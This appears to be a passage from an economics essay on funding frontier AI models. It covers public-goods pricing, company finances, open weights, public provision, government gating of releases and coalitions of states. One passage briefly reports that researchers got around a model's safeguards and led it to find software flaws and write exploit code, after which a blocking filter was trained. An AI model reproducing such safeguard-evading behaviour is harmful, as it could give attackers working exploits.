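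Charging the companies 40, 24 and 16 million dollars would solve the problem. Each pays 80 per cent of what the model is worth to it, the developer gets its 80 million, and the companies gain 10, 6 and 4 million.

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people should pay for public goods in roughly this way. Under his scheme, each person pays a personal share of the cost, set so that everyone wants the same amount of the good. To see how that works, let the training budget vary. Say that with a budget of $Q$ million dollars, each company's benefit is

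$$v\left(\frac{Q}{80}\right)^{0.8},$$

where $v$ is 50, 30 or 20. Doubling the budget then raises the benefit by 74 per cent. If the largest company pays 50 cents of every dollar spent on training, its gain is $50(Q/80)^{0.8} - 0.5Q$, which is greatest when $Q$ is 80. The other two companies also want a budget of 80 million if they pay 30 and 20 cents of each dollar. All three agree on the budget, and their bills come to 40, 24 and 16 million.

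Without an agreement, the largest company would pay for the model alone and stop at 2.5 million dollars, the point at which another dollar of training brings it a dollar of benefit. The other two would copy the model and contribute nothing, because another dollar of training would bring them only 60 and 40 cents. This free riding would leave the companies with a model worth 6.25 million dollars to them in total, instead of one worth 100 million.

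Lindahl's prices also depend on companies being honest about what the model is worth to them. With the same fixed budget of 80 million, each company would pay in proportion to the value it declares. If the largest declares 35 million instead of 50 million, the declared values still cover the budget, and that company's bill falls from 40 million to about 33 million. But if all three understate their values by a quarter, they declare 75 million in total and nobody trains the model.

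### Demsetz's answer

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *The Private Production of Public Goods* (1970) that private firms can supply a nonrival good efficiently if they can exclude people who do not pay. Exclusion makes it riskier for a company to understate the model's value, because a company that claims the model is worthless to it does not get a copy. Demsetz also accepted charging customers different prices for the same thing. A steer yields meat for one buyer and a hide for another, and the two pay different amounts that together cover the cost of the animal. In the example of the three contracts, competition among developers would push the total price down to 80 million.

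The comparison with the steer has a weakness. Thousands of people buy hides, so no single buyer can bargain much over the price. But only one company values the model at 50 million, and it knows that the developer needs at least 30 million from it even if the others pay everything the model is worth to them. The two sides can haggle over the remaining 20 million for a long time.

Timing matters even more for AI, because developers mostly train first and look for customers afterwards. Competition gives the right total only if they compete for contracts before they train. Once two of them have trained equally good models, each would rather sell a copy cheaply than not sell it, so the price falls towards the cost of copying and both lose what they spent on training.

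AI companies come fairly close to matching prices to what each customer is willing to pay. Subscription tiers, half-price batch work and negotiated contracts all collect more from customers who value the service more, and selling access instead of copies of the model makes resale harder. Their accounts would be needed to tell whether this revenue covers the cost of training.

### What paid services earn

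Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated the finances of OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's flagship model for four months from August 2025. OpenAI's revenue in those months was about 6 billion dollars, and running all its models cost about 4 billion, which left 2 billion. In the four months before the launch, the company had spent about 5 billion on research and development. At that rate, 500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the 5 billion.

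GPT-5 lost its lead within about three months, arguably to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights are also private. A competing paid service can therefore cut short the time a developer has to recover its costs, well before an open model catches up. But the estimate depends heavily on which research counts as GPT-5's, and Sevilla and colleagues admit there is no clear way to decide. If three fifths of the 5 billion went on work that later models also used, GPT-5 just about paid for itself.

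OpenAI as a whole is losing large sums. In 2025 it spent about 34 billion dollars, roughly 19 billion of it on R&D, and took in about 13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of 10 billion dollars and an adjusted operating loss of 10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about 2.09 dollars per dollar of revenue that quarter, down from 2.50 the quarter before.

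Anthropic sells much the same kind of service and roughly breaks even. Its operating loss in 2025 was more than 8 billion dollars (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the third quarter of 2026, Dina reports, it had revenue of almost 17 billion and an operating loss of 567 million, though it made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue on the adjusted measure. The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap in profits.

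*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the industry's losses to growth. Suppose a company wants to spend as much on R&D this year as it will spend on serving customers next year. Let $m$ be its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for inference, and let its spending on inference grow by a factor of $g$ each year. Profit from serving customers then covers R&D when

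$$\frac{m}{1-m} = g.$$

A company needs a margin of 50 per cent to cover its R&D if it has stopped growing, and 75 per cent if it triples every year. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI's margin rose from 33 to 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, so on this rule it could not cover its R&D even without growth.

The post is probably right that growth accounts for much of the losses, but slower growth would only help if competitors slowed down too. If only one developer cut its R&D, customers could soon get everything it offered elsewhere, and its margin would fall along with its costs.

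Anthropic's near break-even also depends on continued growth. It has signed contracts for 630 billion dollars of computing capacity and must pay for 70 per cent of it even if it goes unused (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If open models took its customers, Anthropic would still owe that 441 billion dollars, which is six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### What one training run costs

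The training run that produces a finished model accounts for surprisingly little of this spending. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations. Users in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, noted that this figure includes post-training, and one added that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it.

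An Nvidia H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ calculations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, a training run of $10^{26}$ calculations would take 56 million chip-hours and cost about 170 million dollars at 3 dollars per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on computing for R&D in 2025, so this run would be about 4 per cent of that. The rest presumably went on experiments, abandoned runs, smaller models and producing training data.

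A follower can skip many experiments because it already knows that the result is possible, and often knows roughly how to get it. By the same arithmetic, the $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ calculations that Epoch AI attributes to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would cost about 10 million dollars. Moonshot also paid for research and staff, so its total cost was much higher. But the gap between 10 million dollars and several billion helps explain why many more companies can afford to publish good models than to develop the leading ones.

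### Firms that give models away

A company can recover the cost of training an open model by using it to increase sales of something else. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, Nvidia plans to spend 26 billion dollars over five years on open-weight models, partly to keep developers on its chips. Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, along with training data and recipes. *Open-Source Speed Demon* calls the model the first leading open model from the United States since Meta's Llama 4.

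Nvidia's plan looks affordable at 5.2 billion dollars a year. The company keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs, so about 7.4 billion dollars of extra sales a year would cover it. Nvidia had sales of more than 200 billion dollars in the financial year that ended in January 2026. But a customer who switches from GPT to Nemotron may have been using Nvidia chips either way. The plan pays for itself only if free models increase total AI use or stop developers from moving to other chips, so Nvidia's motive will last about as long as its dominance of the chip market.

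Cloud companies have a similar reason to publish, and Amazon and Alibaba have both done so. But every other host can then sell the same model. Suppose an open model costs 80 million dollars and adds 200 million to hosts' combined profits. A company with half the hosting market gains 100 million and publishes the model. One with 30 per cent gains 60 million and does not, although hosts as a group would gain far more than the model costs. The free riders are now hosts instead of users, and more competition among hosts makes the problem worse.

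Meta has no large cloud business and hoped to gain from cheaper AI inside its own products. That motive has already weakened. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last Llama model and that Meta was turning to closed models. Alibaba also kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 ended free access to its programming tool, Qwen Code.

Other companies moved toward open weights instead. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, and Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. Companies evidently decide whether to release weights one model at a time, so one release is weak evidence about the next.

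### Firms trying to catch up

A developer that is behind loses little by publishing its model's weights, since few customers would pay a premium for the model anyway. It gains users, attention and a reputation that helps it hire and raise money. Z.ai and MiniMax, which have published weights, had to disclose their accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI compares these accounts with its figures for Anthropic, which are based on press reports.

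| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million dollars) | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for R&D (million dollars) | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference (million dollars) | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| R&D computing per dollar of revenue | 0.91 | 2.68 | 6.78 |

Z.ai's investors were paying for a good that anyone could download. They presumably expect the company to charge for something eventually, whether later models or services built around the free ones.

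Popularity alone will not earn an open model's developer much money. On the software company Vercel's gateway, open models handled 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026 but received only 14 per cent of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). Customers therefore spent nearly eight times as much per token on closed models as on open ones. Some of the 14 per cent also went to hosts that had not helped train the models.

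Catching up is the least durable commercial motive because it ends once a company succeeds. A company with the world's best model can charge for it, and its investors will want it to. Moonshot already sells access to its flagship for a short time before publishing the weights. If one of the Chinese developers takes the lead and still publishes its weights on the first day, it will have another motive.

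### States and donors

Governments want models that foreign companies cannot switch off. Hrant Kostanyan makes this case in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), noting that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs. He works for Reflection, which develops open models and would benefit from the investment he recommends. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments, whose approaches range from paying private companies to build AI to offering a public alternative.

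The desire for independence is likely to last, but a state can satisfy it by owning a model without publishing it. The same desire also leads to duplication. European countries used public computing grants to train separate models for their own languages, and Tan and colleagues say that this spread the resources too thinly for anyone to train a frontier model. Several of those countries now work together in OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions.

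Public money has the clearest role in funding models for small languages. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori, for which there is almost no commercial market. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for it anyway. No company is likely to take over this work or be deterred by a public competitor.

Donors have given steady but much smaller support. The Allen Institute for AI, founded by Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, publishes its OLMo models with their training data. In January 2026 people downloaded OLMo 3-7B about 170,000 times, a small fraction of the downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Public computing can narrow such gaps. LAION, a non-profit that trains on public supercomputers, has a model connecting sound and language that people downloaded 14 million times that month.

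OpenAI began as a donor-funded non-profit in 2015. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received less than $140 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise more. Tan and colleagues note that it had also considered asking for public funding.

### Public budgets beside private ones

OpenEuroLLM started in 2025 with a budget of about 37 million euros. It has since received more than 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers, worth 30 million dollars at 3 dollars an hour. If every chip were as fast as an H100, that time would allow $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, about three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Some of the chips are older, so the true figure is lower. The consortium has so far released small baseline models that Tan and colleagues consider unremarkable beside Qwen or DeepSeek, but it received the computing time only recently.

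In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised the Allen Institute 152 million dollars for open models. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the whole grant in less than a day and a half. In February 2025 the European Union announced a much larger plan, 20 billion euros for AI "gigafactories", but it would take the EU several years to spend about as much as OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025.

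These budgets are too small to build a leading public model but large enough to build one that follows the leaders. A public laboratory that spent 200 million dollars a year could plausibly stay within a year of the frontier if it hired good staff and trained one model instead of twenty. It would still depend on others to explore new methods.

### Grants, prizes, purchases and levies

A tax-funded grant resembles Lindahl's scheme, but uses taxes instead of prices fitted to each person. Nobody can opt out of the tax, so free riding is no longer a problem, although people who have no use for the model also pay. The developer gets the money before it starts work, which suits universities and non-profit groups that could not borrow 80 million dollars. Taxpayers bear the risk that the model turns out to be poor.

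Prizes shift that risk to the developer. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to 20,000 pounds for a way to find longitude at sea, without having to guess who would find one. A government could likewise pay for the first published model to pass a set of secret tests. But if two developers each spend 80 million dollars on training with an even chance of winning, the prize has to be 160 million for them to break even on average, and the public pays twice what the winning model cost to train. Small developers could not afford to enter.

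The economist Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998) suggests a different kind of reward. The state holds an auction to learn what a patent is worth, buys it at a price based on the bids and lets everyone use the invention. Occasionally the top bidder gets the patent instead, which gives bidders a reason to bid what they think it is worth. France did something similar in 1839 when it bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. A government could buy a model's weights in the same way once a newer model has replaced it and little profit remains. The price should be modest, unless the developer fears that the old weights would reveal methods it still uses.

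In an advance purchase, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed 1.5 billion dollars to pneumococcal vaccines this way in 2009. A government could likewise set a standard for open models and promise the developer of any model that met it 10 cents per million tokens used, wherever people ran the model. Recovering 80 million dollars would take 800 trillion tokens, or about 30 weeks of OpenRouter's entire traffic in March 2026. The public would pay nothing for a model that nobody used, but the developer would have to finance the training itself, and somebody would have to stop it from generating meaningless tokens to collect more money.

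A levy on hosting puts the cost on users. Germany has done this for home recording since 1965 by charging makers of recording equipment and passing the money to copyright holders. A small levy wastes little. In the earlier example, with a million potential subscribers and a service that costs 20 dollars a year to provide, a levy of 5 dollars would raise about 4.4 million dollars and destroy about 62,500 dollars of value, or 1.4 cents for each dollar raised. The monopoly price of 110 dollars destroyed 50 cents of value for each dollar of profit. However, hosts abroad and companies that run models on their own machines would escape the levy. If it covered only open models, it would also push customers towards closed ones.

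A grant to one well-run laboratory seems the best of these ways to fund a model that follows the frontier, with purchases of retired weights as a cheap addition. A levy would make sense later, if a few large hosts served most open models and their governments could agree on a rate. No public body has offered enough money to replace what customers and investors now pay for frontier research.

### The missing cost figures

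Whether paid services can keep funding frontier models depends on each model's monthly gross profit, how many months pass before customers can get an equally good model elsewhere, and the R&D spent on that model alone. Outsiders can estimate the first two. For GPT-5 they were about 500 million dollars and three or four months, which would have roughly covered its own R&D if that was nearer 2 billion dollars, but not if it was nearer 5 billion.

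The case for public funding depends on the full cost, including staff, data and failed runs, of reaching an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. If that cost is around 100 million dollars, governments can afford to publish good models indefinitely. If it is several billion, they will have to rely on companies, which could stop publishing theirs.

Developers rarely publish such numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they divide their computing. These reports would be most useful if they separated final training runs from experiments. A government that pays for a model could require its developer to publish the full cost.

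## Which provision regimes are stable

A *provision regime* determines who makes a model, who pays for it and who may use it. Selling subscriptions to a private model is one regime, and having a state laboratory give its model away is another. A regime lasts if it meets four conditions. Its income must cover the cost of training as well as chips. No group of users, firms or states should be able to do better by leaving. It must exclude everyone it means to exclude and no one else. It must also stop users from crowding one another when the chips are at capacity.

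### Groups that can leave

Game theorists call the arrangements that pass the test about leaving the *core*, an idea that Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s. Let $C(S)$ be the lowest cost at which a group of users $S$ could serve itself, and let $x_i$ be the regime's charge to user $i$. A set of charges is in the core if it covers the total cost and

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \le C(S) \quad \text{for every group } S.$$

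Suppose a developer spends 1 billion dollars a year on training, and each of its ten million users costs 100 dollars a year to serve. The total is 2 billion dollars a year, or 200 dollars per user. If a million users left and trained their own model, they would each pay 1,100 dollars a year. Any smaller group would pay more than 200 dollars per user, so charging everyone 200 dollars is in the core.

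Unequal prices can also be in the core. The developer could charge five million office workers 300 dollars each and five million students 100 dollars each, because the office workers would still pay 300 dollars each if they left as a separate group.

Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model. A breakaway group of any size can rent chips and run it for 100 dollars per member. If the developer charges any group more than that, the group is better off leaving, but charging everyone 100 dollars raises only half of the 2 billion dollar cost. The core is now empty, because no set of bills covers the cost and keeps everyone in.

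The service can survive if its model is better than the open one and users think the lead is worth at least 100 dollars a year. If the value users place on the lead is spread evenly from 0 to 300 dollars, the average user would pay 150. That may not be enough, because when the users who value the lead least leave, the others have to cover their share of the training cost.

| Users (million) | Bill for each (dollars) | Users who think the lead is worth the extra (million) |
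|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 6.7 | 250 | 5 |
| 5 | 300 | 3.3 |
| 3.3 | 400 | 0 |

Everyone ends up on the open model, although the lead was worth 1.5 billion dollars to users and cost 1 billion. No single price prevents this. The developer raises the most by charging 150 dollars above the cost of serving each user, which half of them will pay, and that brings in 750 million. With Lindahl's personal prices, it would break even by charging each user two thirds of what the lead is worth to them. If the lead were worth up to 400 dollars per user instead of 300, charging 200 above the cost of service would raise exactly 1 billion from five million users, and the other five million would use the open model.

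### Paid service

In 2026 the best closed models were still far enough ahead to keep the customers who spent the most. On Vercel's gateway, for example, most of the work that had moved to open models brought in little revenue.

Crowding can also drive customers to another paid service. By April 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at 30 billion dollars a year, more than three times the rate at the end of 2025, and its service was having outages. Nolan reports that some subscribers cancelled, and that OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute. Software faults caused part of the trouble, so the episode is weak evidence of how many customers crowding alone would drive away. The share can't have been large, because Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled again by the third quarter.

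Anthropic tried several ways to ration its chips. In April it tested a $20 plan without Claude Code on about 2 per cent of new subscribers. When it launched its Fable 5 model in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then sell it through separate credits until supply caught up with demand (Quartz, 2026). The predictable monthly fee would still cover older models under their usual limits, so subscribers would pay separately only for the newest model, for which demand is least predictable.

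A paid AI service fails when customers will not pay enough to cover the cost of staying ahead of competitors. The company can cut its training budget, but that shrinks its lead and drives away more customers. Eventually it becomes another host selling tokens near cost, unless it has another business that benefits from cheap AI, as Nvidia does with chips.

### Gated release

Defenders at nearly 50 organisations got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

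A small club can't fund a frontier model for long unless its members pay enormous fees or the developer covers the cost from other sales. If training costs 1 billion dollars a year, 200 members would each owe 5 million dollars a year before paying for any computing they use, and 20 members would each owe 50 million. A developer that can't raise the money in either way has to admit more members.

After 63 days of restricted access, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Glasswing's 200 member organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The model was now a paid service with a vetted tier, and millions of ordinary customers could help pay for it.

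Crowding is rarely a problem for a gated model, because few people are allowed to use it. Nolan describes speculation that Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos to avoid crowding because it was short of chips. Anthropic said it was guarding against security risks, and both explanations could be true.

Exclusion is where gates run into trouble, and the American government's involvement in 2026 showed two ways in which it can go wrong.

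### Government control of releases

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with AI developers and a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before other partners received it, and the government would help choose those partners. Nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing.

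Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them.

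Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order cut off every Fable 5 user to withhold a capability that anyone could get by downloading an open model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

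In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before launch, the first such request to an American company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to them as a long-term default, arguing that they keep the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July.

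Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. A White House official told CNBC that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Adam Conner disagrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the steps together add up to a licence, though no single step created one, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's conduct supports him. It postponed a planned launch and then called the delay a bad default, which a company that was free to choose would probably not have done.

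The arrangement has a weak legal basis, though. According to a post on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is a strained basis for withdrawing a model. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry that would have covered model weights was part of a rule the same administration had withdrawn in May 2025. A company that sued might therefore win, so the regime depends partly on companies being unwilling to sue.

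It also depends on a list that few people have seen. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the trusted-partner programme is highly sought after in corporate America, although hardly anyone outside the administration understands how it works. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers. A firm that doesn't know how to join can't count on membership, so it has good reason to keep another supplier.

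A larger gap is that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 17 July, nine days after the go-ahead for GPT-5.6, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as largely level with Fable and GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 was still far behind American models at exploiting security flaws, the ability the framework is about. A company without access to the restricted American models can wait for the next Kimi, and a foreign company may prefer it. Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm, warned in June in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers.

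Gating also shortens the time a developer has to sell a model before competitors catch up. Suppose open models catch up five months after a developer finishes a model, whether or not the developer has released it. Thirty days of government testing followed by thirty days with trusted partners would leave three months of general sales instead of five. The loss is smaller if followers learn mainly by training on the model's public answers, because gating then delays them too.

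Each American developer would therefore gain by skipping the gate while its competitors waited behind it. The threat of another 12 June prevents that, but it does not deter a developer in Beijing. If open models catch up in hacking too, a gate around a closed model will no longer keep anyone from its capabilities. Until then, the gate tends to become either a tier of a paid service or a state licence.

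### Open weights with competing hosts

Once a model's weights are public and many companies host it, users can't do better under another arrangement, because any group can already run the model at cost. Nobody tries to exclude users, so the arrangement doesn't depend on exclusion working. Hosts can charge congestion tolls to limit crowding, and for a large host these can nearly cover the cost of the chips.

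Training is the only part that users don't pay for, because they can free ride on whoever does. The regime can therefore be stable with its current model but unable to produce the next one.

The supply of open-weight models depends on sponsors, whose motives range from selling chips to catching up with a leader, and most of those motives can lapse. The law is a smaller threat, at least in the United States. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

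If the sponsors stop publishing, hosts can keep selling the last open models for years. Users who need something better return to a paid service, which can charge them more as the open models fall further behind.

### Public provision

Governments already run a good many AI projects, though most of them provide something other than a finished service for the public.

| Project | What it has built | Who may use it |
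|---|---|---|
| BigScience | BLOOM (2022), a model with 176 billion weights, trained on a French public supercomputer | Anyone, under a licence that forbids some harmful uses |
| ALIA, Spain | A model with 40 billion weights, strong in Spain's own languages | Anyone |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Models with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages | Anyone |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Models for South-East Asian languages | Anyone |
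| EU AI Factories | Supercomputers, with staff who help users | Mainly European researchers, start-ups and smaller firms, by application |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | Computing, data and models that agencies and companies contribute | Researchers and teachers based in the United States, by application |

*Public AI*, a 2025 white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, ranks AI projects on a six-level scale of publicness. The scale runs from companies that publish a tool, as Meta did with PyTorch, to ALIA, a public model made with public data and public computing. The Allen Institute's OLMo is one level below ALIA because it runs on commercial chips. The ranking also bears on stability, since ALIA could continue if every technology company withdrew its support, though not without Spanish government funding.

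Taxes remove the free riding that undermines open weights, but people who pay the tax can still stop using the service. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes this effect in the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad for years because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. A public chatbot a year behind the frontier could stay bad for the same reason. Its heaviest users would pay for a better one and lose interest in improving the public one, so a finance minister could cut its budget with little resistance.

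The public model also has to compete with open-weight models that cost the state nothing. Suppose a government spends 200 million dollars a year on a model that stays within a year of the frontier and has ten million users. It costs taxpayers 20 dollars more per user each year than an open model on a commercial host. That is a low price for insurance against companies no longer publishing their models, but it is hard to defend while they still publish them. Singapore's SEA-LION project is an example of where this pressure leads. Its first models were trained from scratch, but later versions adapt open models from companies such as Google and Alibaba. The state adds local languages and testing, while private sponsors still pay to train the base models.

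Crowding is the other weak point, because a free public service has to limit use by some means other than price. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips, which provide about 48 million chip-hours a year, or roughly 42 minutes for each person in the country. Because one batch can serve hundreds of people, that would cover a lot of ordinary chat with a modest model, but it would leave nothing for the researchers who use the machine now. Public projects mostly avoid crowding by asking people to apply and choosing among them, but this also excludes people who would have used the machine well but never applied.

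Garrido-Merchán applies Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources to shared computing. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities have shared for centuries, and found that the lasting ones tend to have clear rules about who belongs, tie what people may take to what they put in, monitor use, and punish breaches lightly at first and then more severely. EuroHPC, the partnership behind Europe's public supercomputers, ties use to contributions by dividing computing time between the EU and the host countries roughly according to what each paid. National projects that give time away have no such rule and rely on a committee's judgement.

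Sitaraman and Parek sort governments' public AI efforts into four models, which they call outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Only a public option competes with private firms for users. Outsourcing is easier for a government with few engineers, but the service lasts only as long as the contract.

### A coalition of states

A group of governments can also share access to models or chips and keep others out. Such a group is comparable to the climate clubs that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries gain from one another's emissions cuts whether or not they make any themselves, so each is tempted to free ride. Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulation of 15 regions, the only coalitions that were stable without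 a penalty hardly cut emissions, but a large coalition held together with a small tariff.

An AI club looks easier to sustain, because it doesn't need a tariff. A stable climate is open to everyone, whereas a government can refuse to license chips or open a model to a particular country. Take five states with two million users each and the same costs as before. Alone, each state would pay 600 dollars per user. In a group of $k$ states, each user costs

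$$\frac{500}{k} + 100 \text{ dollars,}$$

which falls to 200 when all five join. No state gains by leaving, and no subgroup does either.

An open model of equal quality changes that, just as it did for the paid service. A state that leaves can have the open model for 100 dollars per user, so membership is worth only the value of the club's lead over open models, minus the cost of obeying its rules. That cost may be high, particularly for a country that would have to give up sales to China. The comparison with climate also fails because Nordhaus's tariff brings money to the countries that impose it, while refusing to sell chips loses the seller money, so an exporter is always tempted to sell to one more customer.

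The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to such a club. It let 18 allies buy advanced American chips almost freely, barred sales to countries such as China and Russia, and capped sales to most others. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed alternatives that included a worldwide licensing rule without tiers and controls aimed at places where smugglers operate. Neither would create a club, because neither would have member countries.

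The United States has since promoted sales of its AI abroad through an AI Exports Program. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the program should serve as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. In terms of the core, members have no reason to accept a club's rules if it offers them only what they could already buy.

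Sharing models is even less developed. On 12 June the American government issued an export order that barred allies' citizens from Fable 5 on the same terms as other foreigners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as a direct expression of Washington's control over any American AI laboratory.

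An ally that has once lost access to a model without warning has reason to build its own or adopt a Chinese one, however good the American model is. If a coalition of this kind has no rules that bind its strongest member, that member's export policy determines who has access. EuroHPC has held together better. Its members share chips they bought jointly, so no single government can withdraw them.

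### The regimes compared

| Regime | Costs covered | No group gains by leaving | Exclusion works as intended | Crowding in check | Turns into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | While customers pay for the lead | Holds for big spenders; light users leave | For months at a time | Yes, by prices and limits | A host of open models |
| Gated release | No, too few members | No, excluded firms look elsewhere | Until an open model catches up | Yes | A vetted tier or a state licence |
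| Open weights, many hosts | Chips yes, training no | Yes | Not attempted | Yes | Ageing models, if sponsors stop |
| Public provision | While the budget lasts | Heavy users drift away | Yes for computing, not attempted for weights | By application | Public adaptation of private open models |
| Coalition of states | Yes, if members share them | Only while the lead outweighs the rules | Longer for chips than for models | By quota | One state's export policy |

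Every regime in the table has at least one weakness, but the weaknesses differ. A paid service can cover training costs while its lead lasts, but it loses light users. Open weights serve those users well but don't cover training costs. This suggests combining the two.

### The newest model for sale, the older ones open

In the example where users value the lead at up to 400 dollars, the two regimes already coexist. Five million people pay 300 dollars for the newest model, five million pay 100 dollars for the open one, and nobody would prefer to switch. The 2026 market looks roughly like this, except that the newest models and the open ones usually come from different companies. A few companies supply both. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and OpenAI offers an open model, gpt-oss, alongside its paid ones.

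A developer that sells access to its models can publish an old one at almost no cost once someone else's open model is as good, because customers can already get that quality for about the cost of running the model. The developer might also gain some goodwill and a few programmers who learn its tools. Publishing earlier would lose it money, because every improvement in the best open model reduces what customers will pay for the developer's newest one.

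This makes the mixture fragile, because developers would be least willing to open their older models just when no one else was supplying good ones. If American chip rules slow the Chinese developers and the lead doubles in value, from at most 300 dollars to at most 600, the most profitable extra charge rises to 300 dollars. Half the users pay it, which raises 1.5 billion dollars and leaves the developer 500 million after training costs. If it then published an older model good enough to halve the lead, its income would fall back to 750 million and it would lose 250 million a year.

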